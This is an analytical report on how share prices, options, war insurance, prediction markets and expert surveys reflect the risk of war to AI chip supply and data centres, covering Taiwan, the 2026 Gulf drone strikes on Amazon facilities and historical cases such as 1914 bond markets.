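Changes in a share price are easier to interpret than its level. In the ten-year example, a 1% fall in the price corresponds to a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of war, if nothing else has changed.

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on the evening of 2 August 2022, and two days later China began live-fire drills around the island. Taiwan's main share index fell 1.6% on 2 August and TSMC fell 2.4%. Other Asian markets also fell that day, but if fear of war caused the whole fall in Taiwan, it would imply a rise of two or three percentage points in the chance of war. By the close on 5 August, with the drills still under way, both the index and TSMC were higher than before the visit. Nvidia's shares rose that week, then fell 6% on 8 August after the company warned of weak sales of graphics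 chips for video games.

Taiwan's market reacted even less to China's drills in 2025. The index rose 2.8% on 1 April, the first day of an exercise called Strait Thunder, as it recovered from a steep fall the day before. It also rose on 29 December, when China began another large exercise. By comparison, it fell 9.7% on 7 April, its first trading day after President Trump announced new tariffs.

Investors may have been right to ignore the drills, since an exercise that ends on schedule does not make war more likely. The longer trend is harder to dismiss. Bloomberg Economics' Taiwan Security Index, which is based on Chinese military activity and official rhetoric, was below its August 2022 peak in February 2026 but had risen markedly since President Lai Ching-te took office in 2024. Taiwanese shares rose over the same period because demand for AI chips increased their peacetime value, which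 could easily hide a growing discount for war.

Amazon's shares closed little changed in the two days of trading after drones first damaged its facilities. The first drones struck on a Sunday, when American markets were closed. The shares then fell from $210.00 to as low as $203.46 before closing at $208.39, down 0.8%, apparently on Monday 2 March, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news. Amazon confirmed the strikes after the market had closed that day, at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). The next day the shares closed at $208.65, up 0.1%, according to Parameter's *Amazon AMZN stock steadies after AWS drone attacks in UAE and Bahrain*.

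The two-day loss of $1.35 a share took about $14 billion off Amazon's market value, far more than the damage to three data centres in the Gulf was likely to cost. But Amazon's shares often move by that much for no obvious reason, and the whole market was reacting to the start of a war, so the share price cannot show how much investors expected the damage to cost.

Amazon's accounts are more informative. Its first-quarter report (Amazon, 2026) combined the charges for the damaged data centres with other items in a $447 million line, which was less than 2% of the quarter's operating income of $23.9 billion. That figure does not cover damage after March or show how much business the Gulf regions lost, but investors seem to have been right that the strikes were minor for a company of Amazon's size.

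Share prices reacted much more strongly to ordinary business news. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, when it reported disappointing results (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Investors were worried about how much cash Amazon was spending on AI.

Yandex lost a much larger fraction of its capacity than Amazon did, but its shares trade in Moscow, where sanctions and Russian controls keep out most Western investors. Yandex's share price is therefore a poor guide to how world markets would value an AI company under attack.

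### Options, currencies and credit

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below the current one, the option pays out only if the share price collapses. Suppose a share trades at 85 and a one-year put lets its owner sell at 40. If a war would cut the share price to 20, the put would then be worth 20, so a 2% chance of war adds 0.40 to its fair price. If the put costs 1.00, the other 0.60 could reflect the chance of an ordinary crash, a higher chance of war or the seller's profit.

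*The Price of Political Uncertainty* (Kelly, Pástor and Veronesi, 2016) studied national elections and international summits, whose dates investors know in advance. It compared options that expired just after an event with options that expired before it or much later. Protection that covered the event cost about 5% more on average. Researchers could use the same method for a Taiwanese presidential election, but not for a surprise attack, which has no scheduled date. Most exchange-traded options also expire within two or three years, so their prices are of little use for estimating the risk of war in the 2030s.

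*Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) studies exchange-traded funds that hold Taiwanese shares. It examines how extreme their losses are and whether volatility persists and responds differently to good and bad news. It then builds portfolios and tests whether their ranking changes when risk is measured by extreme losses instead of variance, which treats gains and losses alike. The study argues that variance alone cannot properly describe unlikely but severe disruption in the Taiwan Strait. But past returns include no war over Taiwan, so even a good measure of extreme losses cannot show how likely a war is or how it would affect the funds.

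Other markets probably add little evidence about the risk of war. Credit default swaps insure lenders against a borrower's default, and Taiwan's government owes almost nothing in foreign currency, so investors have little reason to trade swaps on its debt. The Taiwan dollar responds to the central bank and to exporters and life insurers with large holdings of US dollars. In May 2025 the currency had its biggest daily rise in decades, amid speculation about a trade deal with the United States.

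### What investors and companies do

Warren Buffett is the best-known investor to pull money out of Taiwan. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, bought about $4 billion of TSMC shares in the third quarter of 2022, then sold 86% of them in the next quarter and the rest by the end of March 2023. Buffett praised TSMC's management but said he felt better about having money in Japan than in Taiwan. TSMC's American-listed shares traded below $100 when Berkshire sold and at about $300 at the end of 2025.

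The sale shows that one careful investor considered the risk too high for the price. But Berkshire was still exposed through its largest shareholding, a stake of more than $100 billion in Apple, which depends on TSMC for its iPhone chips. Buffett may have reasoned that Apple would survive a war and TSMC might not, but to avoid the risk completely, an investor would have had to sell much of the American technology sector.

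TSMC warns in its annual reports to American regulators that tension between China and Taiwan could harm its business, and that such tension has sometimes lowered the share prices of Taiwanese companies. Nvidia warns in its own reports that its suppliers are concentrated in Asia and that conflict involving Taiwan could interrupt production. Neither company estimates how likely a war is or how much it would lose from one. American shareholders can sue a company that conceals an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every serious one. A warning is therefore weak evidence that managers expect the event.

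Spending is better evidence, because a company loses money if it misjudges the risk. In February, just before the war with Iran, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. In July, after the strikes, it raised the figure to $220 billion. D'Innocenzio reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, kept to that plan in October. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years. Most of the new spending is outside the Gulf, so it is better evidence of demand for AI than of the region's safety.

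Amazon remains interested in the Gulf, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate but failed.

Companies can keep building even if they take war seriously, because AI data centres can pay for themselves quickly. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that Amazon expects a return on its spending within two to four years. If the risk of war is 2% a year, the chance of war within four years is about 8%, which a developer that expects high profits can accept.

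### What ordinary insurance leaves uncovered

Standard property policies pay for fires, storms and accidents but usually exclude war. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* (2026) reports that business interruption policies, which replace lost income, typically exclude it too. Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* explains that owners can buy war cover through political violence or war policies, or through a special section of an existing policy.

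Other gaps in cover particularly affect data centres. Traditional property policies exclude the loss of electronic data, and few insurers fully cover the revenue an operator loses when it breaks its service guarantees, according to Insurance Business' *Lloyd's sounds alarm on "disorderly" climate transition risks intensifying*. An Amazon customer whose only records were in Bahrain could therefore receive nothing from its property insurance for losing them.

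Many losses also start away from the insured site. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide for data-centre companies, notes that a distant attack on a port, pipeline or power station can shut down an undamaged data centre. The owner then needs contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost because of damage to someone else's property. Insurers and policyholders are likely to argue about how directly the insured business must be connected to the damaged one. A company waiting for processors from Taiwan could face the same dispute, and its insurer could also cite a war exclusion.

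Even a company with war cover may wait years for the money. AerCap, an aircraft leasing company, lost planes and engines in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Stewarts' *War and Political Risk The Policyholder Review* (2026) puts AerCap's losses at $2.051 billion. AerCap could recover the full amount under the general section of its policy, but only $1.2 billion under the war section. Different insurers had underwritten the two sections, so each group gained if the court made the other pay. The High Court in London decided in 2025, more than three years after the invasion, that the war section applied.

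War exclusions are easier to apply to drone attacks than to cyberattacks. The American drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, a New Jersey court refused to let the insurers rely on a war exclusion. A policyholder would have much less room to argue that such an exclusion doesn't cover a missile strike by a known attacker.

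Some war policies for ships would also end if a major war broke out, when chip buyers would most need them. The standard London clauses terminate cover automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, or if anyone uses a nuclear weapon in war. Shipowners who wanted to supply Taiwan during a war between the United States and China would have to negotiate new cover, probably with government backing.

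### War cover in the Gulf

Specialist insurers, many of them in the Lloyd's of London market, sell war cover for data centres through brokers such as Aon and Howden. In *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, Hoffman (2026) reports prices given by Joe Peiser, a senior executive at Aon. A $100 million policy against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by 2 April. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the article as a sign that the region will remain risky for data centres after the war.

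Other sources confirm the increase. S&P Global Ratings put war cover for Gulf property at 6% to 8% of its value in early April, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). Saul and Jones (2026), in *Mideast Gulf ship insurance costs soar as US-Iran war escalates, say sources*, found that shipping insurance prices had risen fivefold within 48 hours. Bloomberg's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026) gives a much higher price for crossing the Strait of Hormuz two weeks later.

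| Cover | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million war and terrorism policy on Gulf property, per year | 0.25% of the insured sum | 5% (2 April) |
| War cover for Gulf real estate (S&P) | Well below 1% of value | 6–8% (early April) |
| Ship in the Gulf, excluding the Strait of Hormuz | About 0.2% of the ship's value | Up to 1% (2 March) |
| Ship crossing the Strait of Hormuz | A fraction of 1% | About 5% (16 March) |
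| Largest war policy available for one data centre | $3 billion | About $100 million (2 April) |

A 5% premium covers a data centre for a year but usually covers a ship for only about a week, so the two rates do not imply the same danger. Ships can also leave, as Peiser pointed out, and their insurers can change the price before each voyage.

For AI companies, the fall in available cover is more serious than the higher price. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) puts the construction cost of a single site at up to $20 billion without the chips. A $100 million policy would cover 0.5% of that. According to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026), the insurance broker Willis estimated in July that a large data centre could get up to $15 billion of general cover worldwide. That is 150 times what Peiser thought insurers would risk on war in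 the Gulf.

The largest sites are becoming too valuable for even ordinary insurance to cover fully. Up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026). Rachel Turk, chief underwriting officer at Lloyd's, has warned that technology giants may insure themselves through companies they own if the market cannot serve them. Amazon can afford to do this, but a smaller developer that borrows to build often cannot, because its lenders may insist on insurance. Scarce war cover could therefore leave the Gulf's data centres to the largest companies and to governments.

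The insurance figures also allow a rough check on whether the market underpriced the war. Peiser estimated that insurers had about $50 billion of war policies active in the Middle East, mostly at the old prices. If all of them cost 0.25% a year, insurers would have collected $125 million annually. He expected losses to exceed the $750 million that insurers had lost in Ukraine over four years, which equals six years of those premiums. The old price could therefore have been fair if such wars happened much less often than once every six years. One year of heavy losses does not show that insurers had charged too little, but the fighting continued after April, so the final loss will be higher.

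The new price is also an imperfect estimate of probability. A 5% premium does not mean that one Gulf data centre in 20 will be destroyed each year, because insurers that have just lost money want to rebuild their reserves, and customers who need cover immediately have little bargaining power.

### Small risk, short horizons or useless hedges

The calm in share prices has at least three possible explanations. One is that the risk may be small. If the chance of war over Taiwan is 0.5% a year, and war would wipe out 80% of a company's value, the risk over ten years justifies a discount of only 4%, which would be too small to detect in TSMC's share price. Bloomberg Economics considers the probability low for now but expects it to keep rising.

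Investors may instead be looking only a few years ahead, though this explanation is weaker than it seems. Someone who plans to sell in three years still depends on the next buyer, who will face the risks of later years. Short horizons therefore reduce the discount only if most buyers share them, or if investors expect enough warning to sell before everyone else, which they cannot all do.

If shares are too expensive given the risk of war, traders who notice may still be unable to profit. Someone who bet against TSMC in early 2023 because of that risk would have lost heavily in the AI boom. Shares can stay overpriced for years if betting against them could bring larger losses than most traders can bear.

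The last explanation is that a hedge, an investment meant to pay out in a crisis, might not pay out in this one. Exchanges could close, governments could freeze accounts, and the bank that sold the contract could fail. If a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance of collecting, a hedge against a 2% risk is worth no more than a reliable hedge against a 0.6% risk. Its price would then make war look less than a third as likely as the buyer believes. Prediction markets, where people bet directly on events such as an invasion, have the same problem.

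The lack of reliable hedges is a good explanation for why prices do not reflect the risk of a large nuclear war, since money might be worthless afterwards. It explains much less about Taiwan, because an investor who feared a war there could sell TSMC shares and buy government bonds or farmland, which would probably keep much of their value. The most plausible explanation for investors' calm over Taiwan is that they see a fairly low risk of war and expect enormous profits from AI, though they could be wrong about the risk.

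### Bond markets before 1914

The First World War is the classic example of a war that investors apparently did not anticipate, although a series of international crises had preceded it. Niall Ferguson's *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006) compared bond prices with commentary in the financial press of the time to measure how political events changed investors' expectations. It found that such events affected the London bond market, then the world's largest, much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

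Investors before 1914 had heard plenty of warnings about the financial losses a war would cause. In a 2005 version of the study, Ferguson quotes *The Economist* predicting in 1885 that war would send "a sharp spasm of stringency" through the London money market and depress European government bonds. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch expected securities to fall by 25% to 50% in a war. Investors in 1914 were therefore in a similar position to TSMC's shareholders today, who also have well-known forecasts of enormous losses from a war that most people do not expect soon.

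Ferguson considers whether the spread of the gold standard, closer financial integration or better government finances had made bonds less sensitive to politics. He thinks the growing separation of national bond markets is a better explanation, but concludes that even this cannot explain London's slow reaction in 1914. Moritz Schularick is less ready to blame overconfidence, and finds in *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* that stronger economies explain much of the fall in poorer countries' borrowing costs before the war. He also asks whether better protection for lenders explains some of the rest.

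A single war cannot prove that investors had mispriced the risk for decades. If the risk of a great European war had been 2% a year, the chance of one between 1881 and 1914 would have been about 49%, and an investor who bought bonds in 1890 might reasonably have accepted that risk. The final weeks before the war are stronger evidence of a mistake, because investors in London showed little alarm until late July, although a Bosnian Serb had assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June.

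Investors did somewhat better in 2022. Moscow's main share index lost more than a quarter of its value between October 2021 and the eve of the invasion of Ukraine, as Russian troops gathered at the border and the United States publicly warned of an attack. It still fell another 33% on the first day of the war. Satellites would probably detect a Chinese military build-up, which might give investors a similar partial warning.

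Investors may be unable to sell their shares once a war has begun. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914 and did not reopen until January 1915. The Moscow Exchange stopped trading shares for almost a month in 2022, and most foreign owners still could not sell when it reopened.

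## Expert judgement: risk rankings, surveys and forecasts

Experts can estimate the chance of a war separately from the size of the loss, whereas a share price combines the two. Few experts publish a numerical estimate, and most risk rankings use words such as "moderate" or "tail risk", which can mean very different things from one ranking to another.

### What fund managers call a tail risk

Bank of America regularly asks fund managers to name the biggest tail risk. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% chose an AI bubble in November 2026, up from 23% in October. Cloud companies' ability to service their growing debts came second, and 13% chose an uncontrolled rise in bond yields. In August, an AI bubble, bond yields and a second wave of inflation together received 84% of the votes, according to 许 in *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险，仅次于AI泡沫*. All other risks combined, including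 war, therefore received at most 16%.

These figures are shares of votes, not probabilities. In EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026), the 34% is the share of managers who picked a bubble as their main tail risk. Someone who saw a 2% chance of war and a 30% chance of a bubble bursting could reasonably pick the bubble, even if the war would cost far more. The ranking also changes quickly. Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reported that a third of managers chose bond yields in September. Two months later, fewer than half as many did. The danger to bond markets probably hadn't fallen that fast, so the survey seems to be a better guide to what investors are talking about than to the danger itself.

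Fund managers' worries about AI are mostly financial. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months, and 38% named those companies' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis. Managers still considered semiconductor shares the most crowded trade. A war over Taiwan would also hit these shares, so a manager who sold some of them for fear of a bubble would lose less if war broke out.

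### How the rankings treat Taiwan

The Council on Foreign Relations surveys foreign policy experts each year about conflicts that could harm American interests. For the latest edition, it wrote to about 15,000 people in November 2025, and about 620 replied. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports that respondents gave a severe crisis in the Taiwan Strait a "moderate" likelihood in 2026 and a "high" impact. The survey defines "moderate" as an even chance, which is far too high for a tail risk.

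The event described is a crisis involving the United States and other countries in the region, which could end without fighting or any loss of chip supplies. The 2025 edition described the event in similar words, but Taipei Times reported it as finding a "moderate" likelihood of a cross-strait war.

The Council first put a Taiwan crisis in its top tier of risks in January 2021, and the 2023 edition gave it the same moderate likelihood as the editions for 2025 and 2026. No crisis of that severity occurred in 2023, in 2025 or in the first eleven months of 2026. If the chance had been 50% each year, the probability of three years without one would have been 0.5³, or 12.5%. That could happen by chance, but it suggests that the experts rated the risk too high. They also gave 28 of the 30 conflicts on the list at least an even chance, which is plausible for wars already under way, such as Sudan's,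 but much less so for a clash between great powers.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, rates ten geopolitical risks as low, medium or high, based on how likely its experts think each is in the near term. Its *Geopolitical risk dashboard* (2026) gives no percentages for these ratings. In May, the company rated a regional war in the Middle East high and strategic competition between the United States and China medium, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock flags energy security as top-tier risk amid Iran conflict fallout* (2026). BlackRock described Taiwan as a flashpoint within that competition, so the medium rating also covers disputes that involve no fighting and is not an estimate of the odds of an invasion.

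BlackRock also measures how much attention each risk gets in brokerage reports and financial news. It compares the current level with the past few years, giving more weight to recent readings, so if analysts discuss a risk constantly, its score drifts back towards zero. A low score can therefore mean that investors have grown used to a risk, even if the risk has not changed.

Other bodies use broader categories. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes "infrastructure endangered" among its medium- to long-term concerns. Its survey ranked geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs, first among the risks for 2026 and armed conflict second. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England ask market participants what worries them and group many of the answers as "geopolitical risk", which could mean Taiwan, Ukraine or the Gulf. In 2024 Lloyd's of London published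 a hypothetical scenario to help companies prepare for a geopolitical conflict that disrupts trade and costs the world economy $14.5 trillion over five years.

CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was more specific and put the Taiwan Strait first among its ten risks for 2026. Rankings partly reflect the priorities of the people who compile them, and Taiwan is among the highest priorities in Beijing.

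### The odds of an invasion

The prediction market Polymarket has a contract that pays $1 if China invades Taiwan by 31 December 2027. In late July 2026 it traded at 13 cents, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Read literally, that price implies a 13% chance of an invasion over 17 months, or about 9% a year.

The true chance of an invasion is probably below 13%. A trader who bets against an invasion pays 87 cents and receives $1 at the end of 2027 if there isn't one. If Polymarket pays no interest and the money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who puts the chance of invasion at 8% gains nothing by betting. Sceptics may therefore leave the price at 13 cents even though they consider it too high. Trading was also thin, with about $16,400 changing hands in a day.

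A contract's wording also makes a large difference. Polymarket's earlier contract on an invasion in 2025 counted an offensive to take any inhabited island that Taiwan controls. If the newer contract uses similar terms, it would pay out even for the seizure of Kinmen, a small island group just off the Chinese coast, with no chip plant touched. A looser contract requires only a clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces before 2027. According to Struct's *China x Taiwan military clash before 2027*, an exchange of gunfire would count, but warning shots would not. A blockade in which nobody fired would not meet the terms of either contract, although it could stop chip exports completely.

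Prices can also change too late to be useful. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found a major spike in bets on the war an hour before the American strikes began. Someone may have known about the attack in advance, or traders may have been reacting to public signs. An hour's notice is too short for an operator who needs days to move customers' data to another country.

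The American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, that Beijing has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has set no date for unification. They gave no percentage for the likelihood of an invasion. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The office expects a conflict to disrupt technology supply chains even if the United States stays out.

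The US agencies' judgement covers only current plans for one kind of attack in one year. It doesn't rule out a blockade, a later invasion or a change of mind. A critique in The National Interest (2026) complained that the agencies had hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis. The unclassified version also doesn't explain their reasoning (The Star, *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027*, 2026), so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was. The agencies published it while President Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone towards China.

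### Is 2027 a deadline?

Late in 2025 the Pentagon said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The March assessment that China is not planning to invade that year is consistent with the Pentagon's claim, because an army can be ready to invade without orders to do so. Many people, however, took such statements as giving a date for an attack. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) describes the March assessment as contradicting a widespread interpretation of remarks by William Burns, a former director of the CIA.

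Ningrong Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls the countdown to war in 2027 a mirage. Liu grew up in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, where China is now building high-speed railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from Kinmen. China also subsidises companies there that hire young people from Taiwan. Liu argues that a government expecting war soon would not invest like this, and that Beijing is prepared to wait as long as Taiwan does not formally declare independence.

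The building boom is reasonable evidence of what officials in Fujian expect, but weaker evidence of what a few leaders in Beijing might decide in a crisis. An army could also use the airport and the railways. Liu's argument also depends on Taiwan not crossing that line, which a political dispute could quickly change.

In August, the Council on Foreign Relations published a much more pessimistic report, *Out of Ammo* (2026), which argues that the United States has depleted its arsenal so far that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It proposes a two-year effort to rebuild the arsenal. If the report is right, China has a better opportunity now than it will have once the United States has rearmed, though that does not show that China wants to attack.

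Bloomberg Economics takes a position between the two. It thinks war is probably not imminent and considers both a war and a total blockade unlikely. A blockade is less attractive to Beijing than it looks because it could easily escalate and would not guarantee control of Taiwan. Bloomberg considers a further rise in tensions, short of a major crisis, the most likely of its five scenarios. But it also says the risk of conflict is "moving only one way: up", because China's forces are getting stronger and its leaders less patient.

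Bloomberg and Liu both think an attack is unlikely soon, but they disagree about how patient Beijing is. Bloomberg's case on this is somewhat stronger because it relies on an undisputed military build-up, though neither can observe what Chinese leaders intend.

The argument about 2027 matters less to the chip industry than the risk of war over several years, because most of TSMC's advanced capacity will still be in Taiwan through 2031. If the chance of war were 1% in 2027 and rose by half a percentage point each year, to 3% in 2031, the chance of at least one war in those five years would be 9.6%. Only about a tenth of that risk would fall in 2027.

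### The odds of nuclear use

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked nuclear experts and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median forecaster 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, those answers are roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

The chance of any nuclear use must be higher, because the question excludes attacks that kill fewer than ten million people. A few nuclear weapons used against troops on Taiwan might kill far fewer than that and still end chipmaking there.

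According to the March intelligence assessment, Russia will probably keep observing the norm against large-scale use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons unless the war in Ukraine shifts significantly. Because this covers only large-scale use, it leaves open how likely Russia is to use a single small weapon. The assessment also describes relations between India and Pakistan as a continuing risk for nuclear conflict. In its judgement, neither country wants to return to open fighting, but a terrorist attack could start another crisis. The experts Stares surveyed gave renewed fighting between the two countries an even chance in 2026. They were not asked how likely that fighting was to become nuclear, and the survey's list of 30 conflicts does not include the use of a nuclear weapon.

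### What a 1% risk costs

An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. If the war that Bloomberg estimates would cost $10.6 trillion had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $106 billion a year.

| Chance of war per year | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one war in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $53 billion | 4.9% |
| 1% | $106 billion | 9.6% |
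| 2% | $212 billion | 18.3% |
| 5% | $530 billion | 40.1% |
| 9% | $954 billion | 61.1% |

The last row uses Polymarket's price without adjustment and treats every invasion as the war Bloomberg modelled, so it is almost certainly too high. It is hard to tell from history which of the other rows is closest. Taiwan and China have been governed separately for about 77 years without a full-scale invasion. If the risk of invasion had been a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been 68%. At 2% a year, it would have been 21%. This record favours the 0.5% rate by about three to one, but China could not have mounted a modern invasion for most of those years.

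Even if accurate, an average loss of $106 billion a year would describe the risk poorly, because the world would lose nothing in most years and $10.6 trillion in the year of a war. A fund that collected $106 billion a year, without interest, would need a century to save enough for one war, and the war could come in the second year. The losses would also fall very unevenly between countries, and some companies would not survive.

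The average also depends heavily on the worst cases. To use invented numbers, suppose one Taiwan war in 20 led to a nuclear exchange that cost a full year of world output, about $110 trillion. The average cost of a war would rise from $10.6 trillion to $15.6 trillion. More than a third of that would come from the nuclear case, so an analyst who left out nuclear escalation because it was unlikely would miss a large part of the expected loss.

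A chip buyer or a government should use the expected loss (the probability of a war multiplied by its cost) to decide whether protection is worth paying for, and the full loss if war happens to decide how much protection it needs. Assuming a war over Taiwan has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost about $10 trillion, spending $10 billion a year on spare capacity outside Taiwan would break even if it reduced that cost by about a tenth.

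### Who foresaw the strikes on Gulf data centres?

The strikes of March 2026 provide a test of these methods. The Council's experts did well on the war itself. In November 2025 they judged that renewed fighting between Iran and Israel had an even chance of happening in 2026 and would have a high impact if it did. They also rated American strikes in Venezuela and wider Russian and Ukrainian attacks on each other's infrastructure as highly likely, and both happened.

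But the 30 conflicts on their list don't include an Iranian attack on the Gulf states, and no entry mentions data centres. The only entry about AI is an AI-assisted cyberattack on American infrastructure. The list names the countries likely to fight, so it can easily miss damage to a third country. The organisers also leave out broad technological trends because they find such trends too hard to judge over twelve months.

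In January, the World Economic Forum named endangered infrastructure as a medium- to long-term concern, but drones hit Amazon's buildings less than two months later. BlackRock made energy security a separate risk in its May update, after Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz. The update was useful to investors deciding what to do next, but it came too late to warn them of the closure.

A year before the Gulf attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues included physical strikes on data centres among the steps in their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction. They were considering rivals trying to stop superintelligence, whereas Iran hit ordinary cloud servers during a conventional war. FPRI published *Data Centers at Risk* in 2025. Both works identified the vulnerability of data centres to attack better than the general risk rankings did, but neither estimated the probability of an Iranian attack.

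A forecaster could have made a useful estimate without knowing anything about AI. Drones and missiles had struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019, Abu Dhabi in 2022 and an American air base in Qatar in 2025. The Council put the chance of a new war with Iran at 50%. If Iran had a 50% chance of attacking the Gulf's economy in such a war, and a 20% chance of hitting at least one data centre if it did, the overall chance of a data centre being hit was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. The last two numbers are guesses, and sensible guesses are easier to make in hindsight. Still, a 5% chance in a single year would have justified keeping a copy of important data outside the region.

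One case can't establish which method is best, especially since people tend to remember the warnings that came true. It does suggest treating a ranking as a list of possible wars, then separately assessing what attacks in each war could reach. The Council's list already includes the wars that would endanger a leading AI site in the United States or China, as clashes with great powers, though it doesn't mention the sites themselves.

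### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Who lists it | Stated odds | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Gulf data centres | None of the rankings before March 2026; InvestmentNews reports BlackRock's rating for the wider regional war | No figure for data centres; "high" for regional war (May 2026); even chance of renewed Iran–Israel fighting in 2026 (Stares) | Yes, from 1 March 2026 |
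| Blockade of Taiwan | Bloomberg Economics; Stares lists a severe crisis, which could include one | "Low" for a total blockade; even chance of a severe crisis in 2026 | No, though Chinese forces practise it |
| War over Taiwan | Bloomberg Economics; Office of the Director of National Intelligence; CISS lists the Taiwan Strait in general | "Low for now" but rising; no current plan to invade in 2027; 13% for an invasion by the end of 2027 (Orrery, late July 2026) | No |
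| Strikes on leading AI sites in the United States or China | None of the rankings; Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it | None | No; the sites hit in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine were much smaller |
| Nuclear use | Office of the Director of National Intelligence; Forecasting Research Institute | 1% (forecasters) to 5% (experts) for at least ten million deaths by 2045; higher for any use | Not since 1945 |
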